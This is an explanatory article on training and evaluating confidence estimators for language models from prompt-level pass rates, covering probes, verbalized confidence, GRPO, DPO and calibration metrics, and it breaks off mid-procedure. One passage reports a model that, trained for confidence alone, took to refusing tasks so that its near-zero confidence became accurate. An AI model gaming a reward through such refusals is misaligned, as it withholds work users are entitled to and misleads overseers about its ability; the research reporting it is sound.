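# Training confidence estimators with ranking-based rewards when only prompt-level labels exist

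## What a confidence estimator is and what it can be trained on

A confidence estimator is a model or model output that scores how likely a language model's answer is to be correct. Language models answer nearly every prompt, even those far beyond their ability, so anyone who builds on them needs a way to tell which answers to use. Training an estimator requires labels, and the available labels are often coarser than most training methods require.

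Suppose a team has 10,000 prompts from an old evaluation. For each prompt, the team ran its model eight times, graded the answers, stored the pass rate (the share that were correct) and deleted the answers. The team now wants the model to handle the tasks it can and defer the rest to a person. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the system passes the hardest tasks to a human expert or a stronger model so that it can automate more of the work at a given level of risk. The team's only training labels are the pass rates, such as 0.75.

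### Where the score comes from

The easiest estimator to set up is verbalized confidence, where the language model writes its score as text, such as 0.8. This works through an API, without access to the model's internals, but the scores are usually bad without training. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, for its confidence on maths problems. It solved 14% of them, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.77 on average. Some models do much better. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b gave good verbalized scores on all seven of their datasets, while Qwen3-8B did worse than random numbers between 0 and 1 on several of the same datasets.

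A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that takes the model's hidden states (the internal vectors it computes to produce its next word) instead of its text and outputs a number. The team needs access to those vectors, but Yang and colleagues found that running a probe takes less compute than generating one token. Hidden states can also carry information that the written score lacks. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a reasoning model overstated its confidence on factual questions, while a linear probe on its hidden state gave scores close to its actual accuracy.

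The team could also train a separate model to estimate confidence from the prompt alone or from the prompt and a finished answer. *ORCE* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) first generates an answer and then estimates confidence for that fixed question and answer, so that training the confidence estimate does not interfere with answering. Rodriguez and Rohrbach object that an external scorer must duplicate knowledge the answering model already has and adds computation to every call.

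The best choice of estimator seems to depend on how much the new prompts differ from the training prompts. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a probe and a separate model on maths and measured how often each ranked a right answer above a wrong one. With a 7B answering model, the probe scored 84% on maths and the separate model 83%. On code they fell to 62% and 55%. Verbalized confidence, after reinforcement learning on maths alone, scored 71% on maths and 72% on code. Li, Wu and colleagues also proposed the verbalized method, so a better-tuned probe might close some of the gap on code. A team that expects its future prompts to resemble its stored ones has good reason to try a probe first.

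Agreement among repeated samples can also serve as a confidence score. In the same experiments, it took about 9,500 tokens per maths prompt, compared with about 10 for a score that the model writes before it answers. Agreement is therefore more attractive for producing labels than for scoring every request.

### Two kinds of label

An answer-level label marks one particular answer as right or wrong. A prompt-level label is a single number attached to the prompt, usually an estimate of the true pass rate

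$$p(x)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,y\text{ is correct}\,],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\pi$ is the model and $y$ is an answer that the model samples. If $c$ of $k$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is $\hat p(x)=c/k$. Six right out of eight gives 0.75.

The team cannot tell from the 0.75 which six answers were right, and because the answers are gone, it would have to sample and grade again to get answer-level labels. The 0.75 can be used to train an estimator to predict how likely this model is to solve a given prompt, but not to tell good answers from bad ones to the same prompt.

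In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models on prompt-level labels. The questions were multiple-choice, and each label was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The researchers added a linear probe and LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices inside an otherwise frozen model) and minimised the squared error between the probe's output and the label. Before training, the models' verbalized confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with true accuracy. After training, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of the training set. The researchers note that part of this increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of the model's words.

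On questions unlike the training data, the scores followed how concentrated the model's answers were, whether or not the answers were right. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained score had a correlation of 0.94 with this concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimator was often far too confident when the model reliably picked the same wrong option, which is a serious problem for deferral because those are the prompts a person most needs to see.

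### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank likelier successes above likelier failures, regardless of the scores' exact values. Four prompts and three made-up estimators are enough to show the difference.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
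|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| One sampled answer | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Flat estimator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Inflated estimator | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Rough estimator | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The flat estimator is perfectly calibrated because its score is always 0.5 and the model succeeds half the time across these prompts. It is also useless for deferral, because identical scores give no basis for choosing which prompts to send to a person. The inflated estimator ranks the prompts correctly, so the team could use it to defer prompt 4, then prompt 3, which is the best possible order. But it gives 0.96 to a prompt that the model fails nine times in ten. The rough estimator gives sensible scores but ranks prompts 2 and 3 in the wrong order.

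Real estimators can also rank answers equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with verbalized confidence on forecasting questions. The two were almost equal at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with scores of 0.756 and 0.758 on the AUROC measure defined below. But when the verbalized confidence was 0.93, the model was right 70% of the time, and when it was 0.75, the model was right only 44% of the time. The probe's scores stayed close to the observed frequencies. Either method would work for choosing which forecasts to defer, but the probe is the better choice if the score will be read as a probability.

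In the formulas below, $s_i$ is the confidence on item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (s_i-y_i)^2.$$

The rough estimator's Brier score is $(0.04+0.25+0.36+0.04)/4\approx0.17$. The flat one gets 0.25 and the inflated one 0.47. Yang and colleagues also use a version that replaces $y_i$ with the pass rate, which suits the team's labels. The rough estimator scores $(0.01+0.01+0.04+0.01)/4=0.0175$ on that version. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the team cannot tell from a bad score which of them is the problem.

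**ECE**, the expected calibration error, sorts items into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ items, with accuracy $\text{acc}(b)$ and mean confidence $\text{conf}(b)$. Split the rough estimator's scores at 0.5. The upper bin holds three items with mean confidence 0.633 and accuracy 0.667, and the lower bin holds one item with confidence 0.2 and accuracy 0. The ECE is $0.75\times0.033+0.25\times0.2=0.075$. The flat estimator gets a perfect 0. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this complaint about ECE in general: it cannot separate a well-calibrated but uninformative forecast from one that really discriminates.

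**AUROC** is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{N_+N_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf 1[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[s_i=s_j]\Bigr),$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ count the right and wrong answers. The table has two of each, so there are four pairs. The rough estimator wins three and loses the one between prompts 2 and 3, for an AUROC of 0.75. The inflated estimator gets 1 and the flat one 0.5, which is chance.

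**Spearman correlation** is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. It can take pass rates directly. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6}{n(n^2-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s rank by confidence and its rank by pass rate. The rough estimator's ranks differ from the pass-rate ranks by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so $\rho=1-12/60=0.8$. The inflated estimator has $\rho=1$. In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) used the same statistic to compare a model's stated certainty with the probability it assigned to its answer, and found an average of 0.42 for GPT-4.

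Ties need care. Give the flat estimator's four scores the average rank of 2.5 and the short formula returns 0.5, which is nonsense: the ranks have no spread, so the correlation is undefined. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) warns that Spearman can mislead when values pile up on a single number. The team should expect this, since eight samples per prompt allow only nine possible pass rates for 10,000 prompts. (AURC and coverage at risk, two other ranking measures, score the choice between accepting and deferring more directly.)

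### How a reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs: it samples some, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does this by comparing outputs to the same prompt. Older methods usually train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the critic and takes its baseline from the group's own scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, each output gets an advantage

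$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has a pass rate of 0.6 and four rollouts (sampled outputs) state confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Li, Wu and colleagues reward a stated score $s$ with $-(s-\hat p)^2$, which gives −0.09, −0.01, 0 and −0.16. Subtracting the mean (−0.065) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.065) gives advantages of about −0.38, +0.85, +1.00 and −1.46. The update raises the probability of the tokens behind the 0.7 and the 0.6 and lowers it for the other two. A clipping rule limits how much any token's probability can gain from one batch, and many versions also penalise drift from a reference copy of the model. If every output in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes this for problems that all or none of the samples solve. The same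 happens under this reward if all four rollouts state a confidence of 0.9.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. Each pair holds two outputs to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

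Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the gradient shrinks once the gap is large. For the prompt above, an output that states 0.6 could be preferred to one that states 0.9. DPO can reuse a fixed set of pairs, which saves sampling, but it discards the size of the preference, so a rejected 0.65 and a rejected 0.95 count the same. This may make the trained confidence scores worse. *LoVeC* (2025), which trained verbalized confidence for long answers with both GRPO and DPO, offers weak evidence for this from a single case study of the next score token the model would write. The scores followed a clear numerical order after GRPO and only a partial one after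 DPO.

Neither method needs a reward with a usable slope, which matters because a rank statistic has none. If the rough estimator's score on prompt 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.55, the order doesn't change and Spearman stays at 0.8. If the score rises past 0.6, the order changes and Spearman jumps to 1. The slope is zero everywhere except at such jumps, so ordinary gradient descent on the statistic would not update the estimator.

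GRPO gets around this because it never differentiates the reward. The expected reward on a prompt is $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$, and the model's parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The reward is a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability, so it can come from a grader or from a sort over the whole batch. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pools rollouts from several prompts, ranks them by confidence and computes each reward from the rank. The model must sometimes write 0.7 where it usually writes 0.5, because a better ordering can be rewarded only if it is sampled. In DPO, the rank statistic is used earlier, to choose which output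 to prefer. ORCE, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach describe it, prefers the confidence that contributes more to the correlation between confidence ranks and correctness rates.

A plain probe outputs one fixed number per prompt instead of sampling one, so training it for ranking requires either adding random noise to its output or replacing the ranks with a smooth approximation. Training it with squared error against the pass rates, as Yax and colleagues did, requires neither.

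## Decide whether the confidence refers to the prompt or to one answer

A confidence of 0.75 can mean that the model answers this prompt correctly 75% of the time, or that the answer it just gave has a 75% chance of being correct. Yang and colleagues use "capability calibration" for how closely a score matches the model's pass rate on the prompt, and "response calibration" for how closely it matches the correctness of one sampled answer.

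The ideal capability score and the ideal response score would be the same for a model that always gave the same answer to the same input, as an image classifier does. Language models usually sample their answers, so the ideal scores differ. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.75, the ideal capability score is 0.75, but the ideal response score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When Yang and colleagues drew one answer per trivia question from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the questions it got wrong had pass rates anywhere from 0 to 1.

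The team should decide which quantity it wants before it trains anything, because its stored pass rates suit only a confidence about the prompt.

### What a pass rate can teach an estimator

Take an estimator that sees only the prompt, so it gives the same confidence $c$ whatever the model goes on to answer. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the true pass rate. Since $z^2=z$ and the average of $z$ is $p$,

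$$\mathbb E\bigl[(c-z)^2\bigr]=c^2-2cp+p=(c-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The left side is the expected squared error against answer-level labels. The right side is the squared error against the pass rate, plus a term that does not depend on $c$. Both errors are smallest at $c=p$ and have slope $2(c-p)$, so training on either label changes the estimator in the same way. Yang and colleagues prove this for the average over a dataset.

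The same algebra works for the team's eight samples. If $z_1,\dots,z_8$ are the grades and $\hat p$ is their average, then

$$\frac18\sum_{j=1}^{8}(c-z_j)^2=(c-\hat p)^2+\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

The team lost nothing by deleting the answers here, because a prompt-only probe would have received exactly the same average gradient from all eight grades as from the single number 0.75. The estimate $\hat p$ is noisy, but no noisier than the grades it came from. Cross-entropy, the other common loss for probes, also gives the same average gradient either way, because it is linear in the label.

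The term $p(1-p)$ also affects how to read a Brier score. The rough estimator from the earlier table had a Brier score of about 0.17 against one sampled answer per prompt and 0.0175 against the pass rates. The average of $p(1-p)$ over those four prompts is 0.165, so nearly all of the 0.17 comes from randomness in which answer the model gave, which no prompt-only estimator could have avoided.

### What a pass rate cannot teach

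The estimator may also receive the answer along with the prompt. If the model gives answer A, which is right, half the time and answer B, which is wrong, the other half, the pass rate is 0.5. That is the only label, so the estimator has to learn from it for both answers.

| Score for A | Score for B | Mean squared error against the pass rate | Mean squared error against right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
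| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.81 |

The error against the pass rate is lowest when the scores don't separate the answers, and swapping the scores of A and B doesn't change it. A better loss would not help on this prompt, because the label would still be 0.5 if B were right and A wrong. Ranking rewards have the same problem because all answers to a prompt share one pass rate, so they tie in the target order.

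Reinforcement learning does not solve this problem either. In the earlier example, the prompt had a pass rate of 0.6, and four rollouts stated confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Even if the model had written those scores after its answers, and the answer scored 0.9 was right and the answer scored 0.2 was wrong, the update would make both scores less likely because both are too far from 0.6.

A prompt's pass rate determines the label of every sampled answer only when it is exactly 1 or 0. An estimator could also learn something about individual answers by comparing prompts. Answers that contradict themselves probably come more often from prompts with low pass rates, and an estimator that learned this might score a contradictory answer below a clean answer to the same prompt. But this would be a side effect, and if the estimator can predict the pass rate from the prompt alone, training on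 the pass rate pushes it to ignore such differences between answers.

The usual AUROC can hide the failure completely. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets nine answers right on the easy question and one on the hard question. Every answer to the easy question has a confidence score of 1, and every answer to the hard question has a confidence score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question.

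Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the two abilities separately. Within-question AUROC compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. The cross-question C-index is the chance that, of two questions with different pass rates, the one with the higher pass rate also has the higher average confidence score. They applied both measures to token-level certainty, which is how concentrated a model's next-token probabilities are, averaged over an answer. They tested five models on two years of AIME competition maths and a set of graduate-level science questions. For every model and every version of the score, certainty was better at separating questions than at separating answers to the same question. For gpt-oss-20b, within-question AUROC was near chance throughout.

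Nobody had trained those scores on pass rates, so coarse labels can't be the only cause of the gap. In general, it seems harder to tell a model's good answers from its bad answers to the same question than to tell easy questions from hard ones. An estimator trained on pass rates has the same difficulty, and its training doesn't directly help with it.

### How well existing methods predict pass rates

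Yang and colleagues tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B (with its reasoning mode off) and gpt-oss-20b. They used seven datasets: TriviaQA and SimpleQA for factual knowledge, GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME for maths, and MMLU and GPQA for exam questions. For each test question, they sampled 100 answers and used the share that were correct as the target.

Every method in the comparison below took only the question as input. For verbalized confidence, the model reasoned briefly about how likely it was to answer correctly and then wrote a probability. For P(True), the researchers asked the model whether it could answer correctly and used the probability it gave to "Yes". The linear probe used the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the model's layers. The researchers also tried adding isotonic regression to the two prompted methods, which fits a non-decreasing map from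 raw scores to pass rates.

The table gives plain averages of their results over the seven datasets. The Brier scores here are the version measured against the pass rate.

| Method | Olmo: Brier | Olmo: Spearman | Qwen: Brier | Qwen: Spearman | gpt-oss: Brier | gpt-oss: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.273 | 0 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.281 | 0 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.184 | 0.21 | 0.238 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 0.49 |
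| Verbalized, with isotonic regression | 0.098 | 0.20 | 0.099 | 0.17 | 0.053 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.150 | 0.20 | 0.294 | 0.32 | 0.194 | 0.18 |
| P(True), with isotonic regression | 0.099 | 0.20 | 0.087 | 0.32 | 0.072 | 0.18 |
| Probe | 0.073 | 0.49 | 0.078 | 0.40 | 0.073 | 0.36 |

The probe was the best method for Olmo and Qwen on both measures, and verbalized confidence with isotonic regression was best for gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen's verbalized confidence, isotonic regression cut the Brier score by more than half but hardly changed the Spearman correlation. This is expected because a non-decreasing map can merge scores but cannot reorder them. If the team's estimator ranks prompts badly, this kind of correction won't fix it.

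A probe can also have a good Brier score even when its ranking is useless. Qwen3-8B answered only 3% of SimpleQA correctly, and its probe had a Brier score of 0.03 there with a Spearman correlation of 0.03. Always predicting 3% would have given about the same Brier score. On GPQA, which had only 348 training questions, the same model's probe had a correlation of −0.01.

These results are for probes trained on questions from the test dataset or a closely related one. The Olmo probe trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, had a Brier score of 0.60 on SimpleQA, far worse than random scores.

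Yang and colleagues also tested whether comparing methods on one graded answer per question, instead of the pass rate, changes which method scores best. In 6 of their 21 combinations of model and dataset, the best method among verbalized confidence, P(True) and the probe could change. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, it changed in 12% of simulated trials. So pass rates are useful for testing a prompt-level estimator as well as for training one.

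### Stating confidence before the answer

A model that writes its confidence before its answer can base that confidence only on the prompt, so the natural label is the pass rate, the share of the model's answers to that prompt that are correct. Li, Wu and colleagues built their method, CoCA, on this idea. For each training prompt, the model writes several outputs, each with a confidence score followed by an answer. A grader marks the answers, and their pass rate becomes the target for every score in the group. The model writes new answers at each training step, so the target reflects its current accuracy. The confidence reward affects only the confidence tokens, and the correctness reward affects only the answer tokens.

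Li, Wu and colleagues trained on maths alone and tested on maths, code and factual questions. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.88 on maths and from 0.57 to 0.73 on factual questions. The gains were smaller on code, where AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and ECE fell only from 0.30 to 0.28.

Li, Wu and colleagues also compared CoCA with RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), in which the model states its confidence after answering and the label is whether that answer was right. With a 7B model, RLCR had the higher AUROC on maths (0.85 against 0.73), but CoCA had the higher AUROC on code (0.74 against 0.67) and factual questions (0.70 against 0.67). On maths, RLCR generated about 840 tokens before giving a confidence, and CoCA generated about 10. Seeing a worked solution seems to help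 a lot on the kind of problem the model trained on and less on others. But the researchers warn that some of their hard maths tests are small enough for AUROC to vary noticeably between training runs.

Training confidence while the model can still change its answers can ruin those answers. In one experiment, the model was trained first for correctness and then for confidence alone. The confidence reward rose, but the answers collapsed. Asked to solve a simple vector problem, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and wrote that it needed more context. If the model refuses every time, its pass rate drops to zero, which makes a confidence near zero accurate.

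This trick would not raise the reward under the team's labels, because refusing to answer does not change a stored pass rate. But it would make the labels wrong, because a stored pass rate of 0.75 describes the model as it was when it produced the graded answers. The team should therefore either keep the answering behaviour fixed while it trains the confidence, or sample and grade new answers afterwards.

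Without training, a model's confidence before solving a problem can predict correctness no better than chance. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared confidence before and after solving across several models and subjects. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC was 0.50 before solving and 0.79 after. The paper concludes that the earlier score alone is not reliable enough for decisions such as which model should handle a request. That seems right for the untrained score, but CoCA's results suggest that training can make it more reliable.

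The best a prompt-only estimator can do is report a prompt's pass rate $p$, so how well it can predict whether a single answer is correct depends on how much pass rates vary across prompts. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 1 and the rest have 0, a perfect estimator predicts every answer correctly, but if every prompt has a pass rate of 0.5, its AUROC is 0.5. The team can check this limit on its stored pass rates before training.

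### Using both labels in one model

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a model to state its confidence twice. It writes one score before thinking, then reasons and answers, and then writes another score. The label for the early score is the pass rate among the model's rollouts for that prompt, and the label for the late score is whether that particular answer was right. The principle is that each label should match what the model knows at the time. (CALIBER stands for Calibration Before and After Reasoning.)

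The early score was difficult to train alongside the other parts of the reward. The total reward adds up answer correctness, correct formatting and the accuracy of each confidence score. GRPO compares this total across rollouts for the same prompt, so the parts that vary most have the most influence. Correctness varies a lot between rollouts, but the early scores vary little and share one label, so their reward hardly differs. Finlay and colleagues found that these scores collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. They fixed this by first training the early score alone, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7B model and 100 of the 500 with a 30B model.

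The training set had 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. For comparison, Finlay and colleagues trained simplified versions of earlier methods, marked "lite" in the table, under the same conditions. CoCA-lite, for instance, applies one combined reward to the whole output, although a main part of the original method was rewarding the confidence and the answer separately. The figures are for held-out problems from the same maths dataset.

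| Method | When the model states confidence | Label | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite | Before | Pass rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| COREA-lite | After | Pass rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
| RLCR | After | Right or wrong | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| DCPO-lite | After | Average of the two labels | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
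| CALIBER | Both | Pass rate before, right or wrong after | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

The paper's headline claim is a 52.5% cut in ECE against the strongest method with a single confidence score. The arithmetic is correct for the 7B model on this dataset, where ECE drops from 0.059 to 0.028. At 30B it drops only from 0.023 to 0.022, although the baseline there is CoCA-lite, which barely discriminated at all (AUROC 0.508). Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same test problems, so all of these figures may make the methods look slightly better than they are.

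The CALIBER figures are for the late score, which had answer-level labels, so they don't show that pass rates alone can produce an ECE of 0.028. The early score, which learned from pass rates, looks much weaker. For the 7B model on maths, it averaged 0.79 when the answer was right and 0.63 when it was wrong, so it carried some information about correctness. For the 30B model, those averages were 0.94 and 0.91. On SimpleQA, the 30B model's early confidence averaged about 0.88, although it answered only 5% of questions correctly.

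Finlay and colleagues tested whether matching the labels matters by training a version with the labels swapped, so that the late score learned from the pass rate and the early score from whether the answer was right. On maths, the swapped 7B model had a slightly lower ECE than CALIBER, 0.024 against 0.028. On three datasets of other kinds of questions, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both sizes. On TriviaQA at 30B, for example, its ECE was 0.111, against 0.256 for the swapped version. The evidence for matching therefore comes mostly from unfamiliar questions. Some of the 30B gap may come from the training schedule, since Finlay and colleagues describe 400 steps of preliminary training for the swapped version and used 100 for CALIBER at that size.

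COREA-lite is perhaps the most useful comparison for a team that has only pass rates. Its model states confidence after answering, but the label is the pass rate, which is the mismatch that CALIBER avoids. It still had an AUROC of 0.793 on maths at 7B, above RLCR's 0.753, and the highest AUROC of any method on TriviaQA at both sizes. This doesn't contradict the example with answers A and B, because these AUROCs pool answers to different questions. The model's reasoning contains evidence of how hard the problem is, so using it can help the model predict the pass rate. If a team has enough compute to generate an answer before deciding what to do with it, training a post-answer score on pass rates is a reasonable way to rank prompts, but not a reliable way to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

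### Match the score to the decision

A prompt-level score is enough for any decision the team makes before it has an answer, such as whether to send a request to a cheap or an expensive model, or whether to hand a task to a person without trying it first. An answer-level score is worse for these decisions because the system has to generate the whole answer before scoring it, which uses up the time and money the decision was meant to save.

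Deciding how many answers to sample also depends on the pass rate $p$. If the team samples $k$ answers, the chance that at least one is right is $1-(1-p)^k$, and one more sample raises that chance by $p(1-p)^k$. After one sample each, a second sample adds 0.09 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9, 0.21 for one with 0.3 and about 0.02 for one with 0.02, so the extra sample should go to the middle prompt. The team could not work this out from the order of the pass rates alone, so this use needs calibration as well as discrimination.

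Knowing whether one answer is right can be a poor guide to whether further samples will be right. If a prompt has a pass rate of 0.5, someone who had seen one wrong answer and took the pass rate to be 0 would predict that the next 64 tries would all fail, when at least one is almost certain to succeed. Yang and colleagues measured this for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500. With 64 samples, predictions from one answer's true grade had a mean squared error of 0.044, compared with 0.003 for predictions from the probe. On AIME, however, the probe did worse than the single grade at four samples for two of the three models.

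The simplest way to choose among finished answers is a majority vote. A confidence score can improve the vote by giving better answers more weight, but a prompt-only score gives every answer the same weight, so the result is the same as an ordinary majority vote. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) tested weighted voting with nine models and four datasets. The best score was the probability that the model would say yes when asked whether its own answer was correct. This score ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 62% of pairs from the same question, and ten weighted votes matched about nineteen unweighted ones.

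The score with the lowest ECE in that comparison, a 0 or 1 that the model wrote about its own answer, was the least useful for voting. After rescaling, its ECE was 0.005, compared with 0.030 for the best voting score. But it ordered only 52% of same-question pairs correctly, and ten votes weighted by it did about as well as eleven unweighted votes.

Deferring to a person after the model has answered falls in between. A score trained on pass rates can identify prompts the model usually fails. But when a prompt has a pass rate of 0.75, the score doesn't show which answers are wrong, so the team must either accept a 25% error rate on that prompt or send it to a person every time.

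Some systems need both kinds of score. Zhou and colleagues used certainty near the start of an answer to decide how many answers to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the votes. Compared with a plain majority vote over 256 answers, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5% and generated 82% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens came from the early decision, while the benefit of weighting the votes varied between models. The team could train a score for the early decision on its stored pass rates, but would need answer-level labels to train one for weighting the votes.

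## Make the prompt-level labels

To label a prompt, the team samples $K$ answers from the model, grades each one and stores the pass rate along with $K$. (The ORCE method of Li and colleagues also gets its labels from repeated sampling.)

The sampling settings, including the system prompt, length limit and temperature, should match those the team will use in deployment. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so eight samples contain little more information than one.

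A modest mismatch in temperature may not matter much. Yang and colleagues resampled answers at half and a quarter of each model's recommended temperature, and average accuracy changed by little more than one percentage point. The Spearman correlation between the old and new pass rates was 0.92 to 0.97 on TriviaQA and 0.85 to 0.98 on MMLU, but only 0.64 to 0.87 on GSM8K. The models solve 93% to 96% of GSM8K, so most of its pass rates are close to 1 and tiny differences determine their ranking. Sampling noise, which would be present even at the same temperature, probably explains some of the lower correlation on GSM8K.

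Grading errors can also change the order of the prompts. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that gradually stopped putting its final answers in the box that the grader checked, so the grader marked those answers wrong. The team should read some of the failed answers to prompts with low pass rates to check whether the labels reflect formatting more than ability.

### How noisy a pass rate is

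If the true pass rate is $p$ and the samples are independent, the standard error of the label is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}.$$

At $p=0.5$, the standard error is 0.18 for $K=8$ and 0.06 for $K=64$. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side, so a label of 0.5 from eight samples could be off by 0.35. Reducing that margin to 0.1 takes about 96 samples.

The standard error formula works badly when the measured pass rate is near 0 or 1. If all eight answers are right, the estimated standard error is zero, but a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 produces eight right answers about 6% of the time.

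For a ranking reward, it matters more how often noise changes the order. Take two prompts with true pass rates of 0.6 and 0.7, and let $A$ and $B$ be their numbers of right answers. The chance that the labels reverse them is

$$\Pr(A>B)=\sum_{i>j}\binom{K}{i}0.6^i\,0.4^{K-i}\binom{K}{j}0.7^j\,0.3^{K-j}.$$

The chance of a tie is the same sum with $i=j$.

| Samples per prompt | Right order | Tied | Reversed |
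|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56.5% | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| 64 | 86.4% | 3.6% | 9.9% |

With eight samples, the labels put these two prompts in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

On average, the best confidence score is still the true pass rate despite this noise, as *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) proves for cross-entropy. Similarly, for ranking, if every prompt has the same $K$, a prompt with a higher true pass rate has a higher expected rank, so the true order still has the highest expected Spearman correlation, though that maximum is below 1.

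### The ceiling on Spearman correlation

Suppose an estimator outputs every true pass rate exactly. Its correlation with the labels is still imperfect because the labels contain noise. Let $V$ be the variance of the true pass rates across prompts and $W$ the average of $p(1-p)$. The labels have variance $V+W/K$, and the estimator's ordinary correlation with them is

$$\sqrt{R},\qquad R=\frac{V}{V+W/K}.$$

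$R$ is the labels' reliability, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between prompts. If true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $V=1/12$ and $W=1/6$, so $R=K/(K+2)$. The ceiling is 0.89 for eight samples and 0.98 for 64. The ceiling on Spearman correlation is the same in this case, because every count from 0 to $K$ is equally likely and ranks rise linearly with pass rates. For other distributions, the formula only approximates the Spearman ceiling.

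The ceiling can be much lower when prompts are similar in difficulty. If the true pass rates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.17, the ceiling on ordinary correlation with eight samples is about 0.71.

The team doesn't know the true pass rates, but it can estimate the ceiling by splitting its samples in two:

1. For each prompt, shuffle the eight grades and divide them into two groups of four.
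2. Compute a pass rate for each group.
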